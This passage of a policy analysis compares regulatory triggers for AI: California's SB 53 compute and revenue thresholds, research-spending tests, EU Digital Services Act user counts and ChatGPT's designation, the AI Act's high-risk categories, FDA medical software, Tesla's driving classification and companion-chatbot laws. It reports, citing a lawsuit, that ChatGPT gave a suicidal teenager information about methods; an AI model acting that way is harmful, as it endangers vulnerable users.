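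### Four companies on either side of the line

Suppose four companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold. The companies are hypothetical.

| Company | Large frontier developer? | If its model is dangerous | If its model is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in sales | No | Miss | Correct |
| Laboratory with no sales, controlled by an investment firm with $2 billion in revenue | Yes | Correct | False alarm |
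| Start-up that gives its model away for anyone to download | No | Miss | Correct |
| Retailer with $20 billion in sales, none of them from AI | Yes | Correct | False alarm |

Risky developers below SB 53's revenue threshold still have to meet the law's basic duties, so the revenue test exempts them only in part. When the law covers a low-risk developer, the cause is the compute threshold, since the additional revenue test can only narrow coverage. For example, SB 53 doesn't cover a bank with $20 billion in revenue that only uses other companies' models.

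For the second laboratory, the result depends on two terms that the law doesn't define. An investment firm's "gross revenues" might include only the fees it charges, or its trading gains as well. "Control" presumably includes a majority stake, but it's unclear whether it includes a 30% stake with seats on the board. If the firm has control, the revenue of every other company it controls counts too, so a supermarket chain in the same portfolio could push the laboratory above the revenue threshold.

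The start-up's case is the most worrying because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Cloud companies may earn a lot by running the model for their own customers, but none of that is the start-up's revenue. An advertising company with billions in revenue would have the full duties if it gave away the same model.

### Danger and the ability to pay

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They object to thresholds based on training cost because several companies often contribute to one model. For example, DeepSeek made a model by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on text from a stronger DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, the research behind the training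 text probably cost millions, and all the related research at both companies cost close to $1 billion. The model's cost could therefore vary by a factor of a million, depending on what regulators count.

Revenue avoids that problem because each company knows its own sales. Appenzeller and Perault add that a company with enough revenue can hire the lawyers and accountants it needs to comply. But a company can also pay them with investors' money. If full compliance costs $2 million a year, the laboratory with $3 billion from investors would spend less than a thousandth of its funding on compliance each year. Appenzeller and Perault concede that revenue can also overstate what a company can afford, because training is so expensive.

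Revenue from AI would reflect how people use AI rather than how developers build it, which is another reason supporters give for using revenue as a trigger. But SB 53 counts all revenue, and a retailer's shoe sales don't show how widely people use its model.

There is little agreement on where to set the threshold. A Colorado proposal used $5 million, California's figure is $500 million, and a Texas proposal used $100 billion. Research on AI risk can't settle which figure is right, because the choice depends mostly on which companies lawmakers want to exempt.

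The Institute for Law & AI prefers triggers based on compute to those based on the developer. If the aim is to identify dangerous models, compute is easy to defend over revenue, because more training tends to make a model more capable and having more customers does not. Revenue is more defensible as a test of which companies can bear heavy obligations, though a test that also counted money from investors would measure this better.

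### Research spending instead of revenue

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies according to what they spend on AI research. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

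They argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. If one is a capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and the other is a much weaker model that has it, an inspector who examined each separately might pass both.

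Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and can become unsafe overnight if their procedures fail. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can assess drugs one at a time.

Much of this argument concerns duties rather than triggers. A law could use a compute threshold to select companies and then regulate their conduct as a whole, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this would bring many of the same benefits. SB 53 partly does this. It requires a large developer's framework to address internal governance and the security of unreleased models, but the framework has to apply only to the company's frontier models. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, OpenAI's framework needn't apply to GPT-5, even if OpenAI has larger models. A law with a company-level trigger and company-level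 duties could cover all of OpenAI's models.

Research spending is also a better guide than revenue to which companies are trying to build powerful models. A research spending trigger would cover the well-funded laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year, even with no customers, and would ignore the retailer's other business. But it would still miss some frontier models. At the optimistic 2024 rental price, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, so the total might reach $700 million, still below the $1 billion threshold. A company that distilled someone else's model could spend far less.

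Research spending is harder to measure than revenue. A company that buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for five years could count the whole sum in the first year or $600 million each year. It would also have to work out how much of the chips' time went to research rather than serving customers. Applying the sample text also takes judgement, because it covers only research that aims at abilities comparable to typical human thinking, or better.

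Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer for how the law should deal with those companies. Part of their response is to make critical infrastructure more resistant to attack. The problem has become more pressing since they wrote in July 2025, because the best open-weight models are now only about four months behind the best closed ones.

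### Counting users

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, imposes its heaviest duties only on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. These services must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, mental health and elections, and undergo independent audits every year. The threshold is about 10% of the Union's population, and the European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level.

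Services publish their own user counts every six months, averaged over the previous six months. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains whom to include, though the guidance isn't binding. A platform counts everyone who sees its content, including people who never log in or buy anything. A search engine counts only people who submit a query and see results from its index. Services should avoid counting the same person twice where possible, but they aren't allowed to track people to do this. They may leave out bots they can identify.

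The European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) concludes that the threshold of 45 million users is "well calibrated". Its evidence is that the Commission had designated 25 services of many kinds, more than it had forecast, and had acted quickly on new ones. Shein, an online shop, reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. This evidence shows that the threshold covers large services. To find out how many harmful services it misses, the Commission would have to study services below it.

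OpenAI reports users only for ChatGPT's search feature. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, nearly four times the previous figure. Because use was growing so fast, the monthly number had probably passed the 45 million threshold by the end of that period. The next count was 120 million, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. By April 2026 the count had reached about 159 million, but the Commission was still assessing the service, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026).

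The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the three services until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, more than a year after OpenAI first reported a figure above the user threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now lists 185.6 million users for the six months to September 2026.

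The difficult question for the Commission was whether a chatbot is a search engine, not how many users it had. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's answer that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web in response to a prompt.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that only a fraction of ChatGPT's users use search, and that it is unclear whether the designation also covers ordinary chat. OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", which they think may include chat. A companion chatbot that neither searches the web nor hosts other people's content would probably count as neither a search engine nor an online platform, even with 100 million users.

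A threshold based on user numbers suits harms that grow with the size of the audience, but it doesn't measure how harmful the service is to each person. Suppose a service with 45 million users seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 450 people. A service with 4.5 million users that seriously harms one in 1,000 would harm 4,500 people and still fall far below a 45-million-user threshold. If a model helps people build biological weapons, a single user may be enough to cause widespread harm. A model that its developer uses only internally has no outside users to count, and the developer of a downloadable model can't count most of its users.

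### Structure, licensing and timing

SB 53's affiliate rule adds together the revenue of companies with the same owner, which blocks the simplest way to avoid the revenue threshold. Without it, a company could train models in a subsidiary that has no revenue and sell access to them through one or more other subsidiaries.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has no affiliate rule, so a group could divide its research spending among several companies. They expect courts to apply existing doctrines that treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking law. They also think evasion would be obvious because few firms are at the frontier. A written affiliate rule like California's leaves less to argue about, even though it doesn't define control.

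Affiliate rules don't apply to contracts between independent companies. Suppose a laboratory licenses its model to an unrelated distributor, which earns $2 billion from it and pays the laboratory $300 million. Without other large income, the laboratory is below the revenue threshold, and the distributor has never trained a frontier model, so neither has the full duties. The public may still use the model as much as if the laboratory had sold it directly. Lawmakers could count the revenue a model earns for all companies, but the laboratory would then need its distributors' accounts. Appenzeller and Perault see a similar problem in cost thresholds.

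Because SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company knows its status when the year begins, but the law can lag far behind its growth. A developer with revenue of $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. If it released a new model in December 2027, its framework would have to cover the model from January, but it wouldn't have to publish risk assessments for that release, because that duty arises only when a company releases a new or substantially modified model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's text reduces the lag by including planned spending, though regulators would then have to find out what a company plans.

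Few AI developers are likely to hold their revenue down for long to stay under a size limit, though economists have studied firms in other fields that cluster just below such limits. Turning away $50 million in sales to save $2 million in compliance costs would rarely make sense. Moving a sale from December to January, so that it counts toward the next year's revenue, costs much less.

The Digital Services Act applies its user threshold to each service separately. A company with five platforms of 30 million users each would stay below the threshold on every platform, even though together they might reach 150 million people. A chatbot's developer could also lower its user count by having the chatbot search the web less often and answer more questions from what it learned in training, which would not make the answers any safer.

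Building a chatbot into another product can also change the outcome. A source at the Commission told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as xAI's Grok is. The Commission has indicated that the Act can cover an AI model inside a service it has already designated. A popular chatbot inside a network with fewer than 45 million users might therefore not be subject to the heaviest duties.

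## Product category as a trigger

European law already regulates the safety of lifts, toys, medical scanners and many other products. Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act uses those laws to decide which AI systems in the products are high-risk. The Act classifies other systems as high-risk using a separate list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment.

### The test in Article 6(1)

To meet the test, an AI system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an independent body checks the product against the relevant safety law before sale.

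Annex I of the Act identifies regulated products by listing the laws that govern them. These laws cover machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among others. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. If none of these laws applies to an AI system or the product it belongs to, the system can't become high-risk under Article 6(1), however dangerous it is. The same chatbot might qualify in a toy but would not in an ordinary phone app.

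A component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if, whatever its purpose, its failure may endanger people or property. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone walks into its work area has a safety function. As an example of the second kind, the guidelines give software that times the closing of lift doors. The provider may intend it only to move passengers efficiently, but a malfunction could injure one of them. The danger must be more than theoretical. Serious psychological harm counts, but inconvenience and purely financial loss do not.

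Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows official technical standards in full, and require an independent body otherwise. Under the draft guidelines, such a product meets the third-party assessment condition whichever option the manufacturer chooses. This prevents manufacturers from choosing their own risk class by choosing a procedure. But the guidelines also make some products high-risk even though no outsider ever inspects them, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this may catch more systems than businesses had assumed.

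The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts. The draft also predates the July 2026 amendments to the Act, so it interprets the old definition of a safety component.

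### How the test could reach harmless functions

The original Act didn't define "safety function". A cautious manufacturer might have worried that quality-control software in a factory, or a feature that adjusts an appliance automatically, performed one. The legislators said they changed the definition because of this uncertainty. According to their explanations, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the old wording risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified.

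The second condition had a different fault, which caused the false alarms over certified radios. Any product that needed outside assessment met this condition, even if the assessment was for radio interference rather than safety.

Neither fault made every connected appliance high-risk, since a system had to meet both conditions. The recitals don't estimate how many products the old wording would have wrongly covered.

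### What changed in July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed parts of the test (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

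Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a company can't escape the test merely by calling a dangerous control system a convenience feature. The main definition also mentions property, but this paragraph doesn't. A washing machine's convenience software that could flood a kitchen but not hurt anyone may therefore fall outside the test.

These changes probably did more to clarify which products are covered than to reduce their number. A comfort feature whose failure harms nobody was never clearly a safety component, and the old wording already led to much the same result under the Commission's draft.

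Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the second condition if it needs third-party assessment solely because of risks that don't affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

A smart thermostat might learn a household's routine and adjust the heating for comfort and lower bills. Its manufacturer might need an outside certificate only for the radio.

| Step | Original test | Test since July 2026 |
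|---|---|---|
| Is it part of a regulated product? | Yes, radio equipment | Yes, radio equipment |
| Is the AI a safety component? | Probably not, but "safety function" is undefined | No, it serves only comfort and efficiency |
| Does the product need third-party assessment? | Yes, for its radio | Not for a reason that counts |
| Result | Probably not high-risk, but open to argument | Not high-risk |

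If the manufacturer builds similar software into a gas boiler to adjust the flame and save fuel, the purpose is still efficiency, but a failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. The software is a safety component under both versions of the test. Gas appliances need outside assessment because of these dangers, so the software is high-risk.

The new text may also cause the trigger to miss a dangerous product. The draft guidelines mention smart door locks as products whose AI could be a safety component, presumably because a faulty lock could trap someone in a fire. But European radio law lets manufacturers check the safety of radio equipment themselves, and requires an outside body only for other matters. If no other product law applies, a smart lock appears not to meet the second condition, even if a fault could kill someone. Article 6(1b) doesn't change this, because it only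 settles whether the AI is a safety component.

The European Commission's other examples show how often a provider's purpose is a poor guide to danger:

| AI system | Intended purpose | Possible result of failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane assistance in a car | More pleasant driving | A collision | Probably |
| Targeting for a crop sprayer | Using less chemical | Spraying people nearby | Probably |
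| Heating schedule | Saving energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertainment | Unsuitable music | No |
| Crop-yield forecasts | Planning | A wrong forecast | No |

### Machinery and the new dates

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, while products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, get most of their duties from their own sector's laws. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a position paper from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, asked legislators to move machinery and radio equipment to Section B and pointed out that the European Commission had proposed the same for medical devices. The July regulation moved only machinery.

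AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but the detailed requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements there that give protection consistent with the AI Act's, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, AI in machines could be classified as high-risk but be subject to few AI-specific duties.

The Commission and the standards bodies have been late before. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that explain how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The delay particularly affects manufacturers that want to check their own products, because to do so they must apply standards or official specifications covering all the Act's high-risk requirements.

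The missing standards were one of the legislators' reasons for postponing the duties:

| Route into the high-risk class | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| List of sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recital applies the exemption to every unit of the same type and model, so a manufacturer that sells one lift controller in July 2028 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new duties. A competitor that launches an equally dangerous controller in September must comply at once.

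This rewards companies for launching early and leaving the design unchanged, even when a major redesign would make the product safer. Companies also can't be sure that courts will apply the type-and-model rule. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for the exemption for existing systems to be in the articles themselves, but the detail about types and models is only in the recital, which guides courts without binding them.

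### When the provider's description decides

A provider can influence whether its system has a safety function, because that depends on the intended purpose the provider sets out in instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider has less control over whether failure would be dangerous, which depends on how the system is built and what it controls. A company could relabel the robot's camera system as a productivity tool, but the system would still be a safety component if the robot kept moving when the camera failed.

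Intended purpose matters most for general-purpose systems, which can do many things that their providers never mention. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that presents such a system as useful for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between a system's described purpose and what it does in practice won't protect the provider.

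A provider that clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials has a much better case, even if some customers ignore the exclusion. A customer that makes the system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally give that customer documents and technical access, but the amended Article 25 exempts it if it clearly specified that the system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The original provider's description of the system can therefore move responsibility to a company that knows less about how it works.

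The European rules on high-risk products don't apply yet, so nobody has seen how authorities will treat a doubtful description. American regulators have more experience with the problem.

### Medical software

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from the product's label, advertising and distribution. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some decision-support software for health professionals, provided the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can review the basis for each recommendation.

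The FDA relaxed its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of several options generally counted as a device. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the new wellness guidance, some wearables can estimate measurements such as blood pressure without counting as devices, if their makers offer them purely for wellness.

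Suppose a company has one language model that reads a list of symptoms and suggests a treatment. It could describe the product in several ways:

| Description | Likely treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Treatment adviser for patients | Medical device |
| Adviser for doctors that shows its reasons | Possibly excluded as decision support |
| Coach for sleep and exercise | Excluded if it keeps to wellness |
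| General assistant, "not for diagnosis or treatment" | Depends on whether the FDA accepts the description |

A doctor who checks the advice may catch an error, so the second description can reflect a real difference in danger. A disclaimer on the general assistant reduces the danger much less if people keep asking it about their symptoms. When OpenAI introduced a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the feature was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. It also said more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

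General chatbots can behave like regulated medical devices. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave clinical scenarios to two widely used language models, and both readily produced the kind of advice that would make purpose-built software a device. The intended-use trigger therefore leaves out systems that do the same thing as a regulated product. The study does not show how often their advice harms people.

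Evidence of injury is mostly anecdotal. In 2025 American doctors described a man who spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide. He told them he had consulted ChatGPT, but they never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish what answers he had received.

The FDA sometimes rejects a maker's description of its product. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a fitness band that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP called the feature a wellness tool, but the agency considered estimates of blood pressure inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Six months later, the new guidance made it possible for similar features to qualify as wellness products. Whether regulating such a feature is a false alarm or exempting it is a miss depends largely on how people use a wrong reading. Someone who stops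 taking medicine because a band wrongly shows normal blood pressure faces the same danger however the band is marketed.

### Driving automation

California's rules for autonomous vehicles depend on a scale from SAE International, an engineering organisation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving under at least some conditions. The scale classifies a system by the role its manufacturer intended for the human, rather than by how well the car drives or how closely people actually supervise it.

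Companies need a permit to test vehicles at Level 3 or above on California's public roads. The state's established rules require permit holders to report collisions within ten days and to report each year how often a human had to take over or the system disengaged. In late 2020, Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-driving feature of its Full Self-Driving package was a Level 2 system. Tesla therefore didn't have to file these reports for customers' use of the feature, even though many ordinary drivers were trying early versions on public roads.

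The classification had some basis, since Tesla required drivers to supervise the system and an attentive driver can prevent many crashes. But people supervise a machine badly when it rarely makes mistakes. In 2024 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finished investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. In October 2025 the agency opened another investigation, into Full Self-Driving, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

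These records show that driver assistance can be dangerous enough to deserve scrutiny, but not that it is more dangerous per mile than the systems California was monitoring. That comparison would require the missing state reports, among other things.

NHTSA had partly closed the gap with a wider trigger. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use shortly beforehand, as well as crashes of more automated vehicles. Relabelling a car from Level 3 to Level 2 can change the details of this duty but doesn't remove it. But the federal reports don't replace California's records of human takeovers, which can reveal mistakes that didn't end in a crash.

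California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising, arguing that names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" suggested more autonomy than the cars had. An administrative judge found the marketing misleading, and the department adopted the judge's main findings in December 2025. Tesla later stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided a licence suspension. The case made the advertising more consistent with the cars' Level 2 classification, which left them outside the reporting rules. If a regulator had instead used the advertising as evidence of intended purpose, as the European Commission's draft does for AI systems, it might have changed the classification.

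### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must give further protection to users they know to be minors, including regular reminders to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

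The definition covers an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It depends on what the chatbot can do, so a company can't leave the category by calling its product an assistant.

The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance or a business's own operations. It also excludes video-game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, and some voice assistants that don't sustain relationships. The word "only" makes the first exclusion hard to claim for a general chatbot that helps with spreadsheets and also discusses a user's loneliness. A company could still argue that its product is a productivity tool and that social conversation is incidental.

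Much of the reported harm involves general-purpose chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts, and it gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure counts users in distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, but it shows why a law limited to products sold as companions would miss much of the problem.

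New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, defines them more narrowly. To qualify, a system must be designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that did everything except ask unprompted questions would arguably fall outside the definition. Removing those questions might make the chatbot less engaging, but it wouldn't change how it answered a user who brought up suicide.

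A capability test also produces false positives, because almost any fluent chatbot with a memory can meet some social needs. A language tutor that remembers a student's hobbies might need a suicide-prevention procedure, although its users rarely discuss anything personal. Such an error does fairly little harm when the duty is to have a procedure and disclose that the chatbot is a machine. It would do much more harm if the same definition triggered a licence requirement or a ban on use by minors.

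The Federal Trade Commission began studying these harms in September 2025 by ordering seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It did not use a product category to choose the companies, and included OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta alongside Character.AI, whose product is built around conversations with invented characters.

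## Lists of sectors and uses as triggers

The AI Act's other route into the high-risk class depends on a system's intended purpose, regardless of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists eight areas in which AI can seriously affect people's safety or rights, and names particular uses within each. A system qualifies by this route only if it is intended for one of those uses, so being sold to a sensitive sector isn't enough.

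| Area | A use on the list | A use outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions | Confirming that someone is who they claim to be |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in electricity supply | Forecasting wind power |
| Education | Deciding whom a college admits | Assigning classrooms |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Flagging discriminatory wording in job descriptions |
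| Essential services | Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Detecting financial fraud |
| Law enforcement | Assessing how reliable evidence is | Tax authorities' administrative checks |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum claims | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge interpret the law | Organising a political campaign's logistics |

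The list is exhaustive. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted by the compliance vendor Modulos, this spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens.

A listed use can differ only slightly from an unlisted one. Under the draft, software that assigns tasks to workers based on how reliable or responsive they have been is high-risk, but software that assigns tasks based on their availability or location is not.

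### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, does preparatory work for an assessment, or detects patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. The fourth condition applies only if the system doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.

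The Act presents these as systems that pose no significant risk of harm. But according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the Commission's draft doesn't require a provider that meets one of the conditions to assess the risk separately. The draft also appears to offer no exemption to a harmless system that meets none of them. The exemption is therefore a proxy too, since it depends on the kind of task rather than on harm.

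No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work or their behaviour. The draft gives the example of a tool that looks for unusual decisions by recruiters. The tool could qualify for the exemption because it detects patterns in past decisions, but if it also takes the recruiters' personal characteristics into account, it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

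A provider that exempts its own system must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in a European Union database. The 2026 amendments kept both duties but shortened the registration form. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendments, legislators deleted a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. The entry still gives the system's purpose and the condition that the provider relies on. Authorities can ask for the full reasoning, but the public can no longer read a summary of it in the database.

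### One recruitment tool through the test

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and copies each applicant's degrees, employers and dates into a standard form. Annex III lists systems for analysing and filtering job applications, so the software has a listed use. The Commission's draft gives such tools, called CV parsers, as an example of systems that meet one of the four conditions. The company must then check for profiling. Copying "ten years as a nurse" into a table presumably isn't profiling, but inferring that the nurse would make a good manager would be. If the software only copies, the company documents its reasoning, registers the software and has none of the duties of a high-risk provider.

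The company then adds a score for how well each applicant fits the job. The software is now high-risk because scoring goes beyond preparing the file and evaluates people. It stays high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every score, because under the draft human involvement doesn't affect a system's class.

Other functions that the company might sell to the same customers fall on both sides of the line:

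| Function | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Flags discriminatory wording in a job description | Not high-risk, no registration |
| Writes a job description from the recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications | May be exempt, with registration |
| Writes a job description and chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Targets job advertisements using browsing habits and personal characteristics | High-risk |
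| Schedules interviews | Exempt, with registration |
| Scores applicants' answers | High-risk |

The company might try to keep at least the parser exempt by selling it separately from the scoring tool. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that, under the draft, linked systems count together if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so providers can't avoid the rules by dividing up a system.

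An exempt tool can still do harm. Suppose the parser fails to read the dates on 5% of CVs because their layout is unusual. If 10,000 people apply and the recruiter searches the table for applicants with at least five years' experience, up to 500 people could be left out of the results without anyone having judged them.

### How many systems the list covers

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Two German studies have since produced higher figures.

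appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified 106 systems under drafts of the law. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the 2023 classifications, notes that most of the systems are industrial and that the sample leans towards Germany. The researchers didn't consider the exemption in Article 6(3).

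The second, much larger study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used a language model with web search to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the public descriptions of 628 German start-ups. Five language models then voted on the risk class of each use, and two human reviewers checked the results. The researchers couldn't classify 69 of the start-ups. They rated 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as high-risk, counting both the Annex III list and the product route. Depending on how many of the 69 were high-risk, the share of all 628 start-ups would be between 23% and 34%.

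The models had rated 197 start-ups (35%) as high-risk. Human reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower class and moved none from a lower class to high-risk. The models may rarely miss a high-risk system, but the reviewers saw the models' answers first, which could have made them less likely to notice any that the models had missed.

The 25.4% doesn't support the institute's conclusion that the Commission's estimate fails for German AI start-ups, because the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted companies and classified each by its riskiest use. The average start-up had about four uses. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, a company with four uses would have a 25% chance of having at least one high-risk use. The institute's result is therefore compatible with a share of uses well inside the Commission's range.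 The real share is probably higher than 7%, since a company that makes one recruitment tool is likely to make others, but the published figure doesn't show how much higher.

The study also ignores the Article 6(3) exemption, as the 2023 study did. This pushes the figure up, because a start-up whose riskiest product is a CV parser could count as high-risk. The figure is also hard to generalise because the sample consists of young companies with AI at the core of their business, which had applied to join a list of start-ups or been nominated by partners such as venture capital firms. An ordinary manufacturer that uses AI to forecast demand would not appear in it.

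Both studies measure the law's coverage. The reviewers checked whether descriptions matched the law, but didn't investigate whether any system had harmed someone or was likely to. The trigger's precision would be 70% if 100 of the 142 high-risk start-ups made something dangerous and under 4% if only 5 did, but the high-risk share would be 25.4% in both cases. A share above the Commission's forecast may mean that the law is too broad, or that many German start-ups work in fields such as medicine and autonomous driving, where mistakes can hurt people. Either way, authorities that budgeted for fewer high-risk systems will have more to supervise.

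### How well companies classify their own systems

Unlike the appliedAI reviewers, who knew the law but had only public descriptions of the systems, providers know their own systems but often don't know the law. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied how people in that position apply the Act's classification rules. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, built an online questionnaire that leads users through the rules and tested it with 78 employees of one large industrial company.

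They first watched 11 people classify real projects, including software that looks for fights in video from trains. Several answered the question about banned practices incorrectly because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use. Others struggled to decide whether their software was an "AI system" at all, or whether it was a "safety component". "Safety component" has a different meaning in European machinery law, so an engineer who knows that law can answer wrongly without noticing. People whose systems had many functions, or were still in development, found it hardest to choose a class. Afterwards, only half of the participants who gave an opinion felt confident using the questionnaire alone.

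Another 67 people then used an improved version unobserved. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and 9 mentioned the one about whether other European laws require an outside assessment of the product. That question belongs to the product route, and answering it can require detailed knowledge of some 20 laws. The list of uses may be easier to apply, but an industrial company is a poor place to test this because it probably has more projects involving machines than projects involving asylum claims or school admissions.

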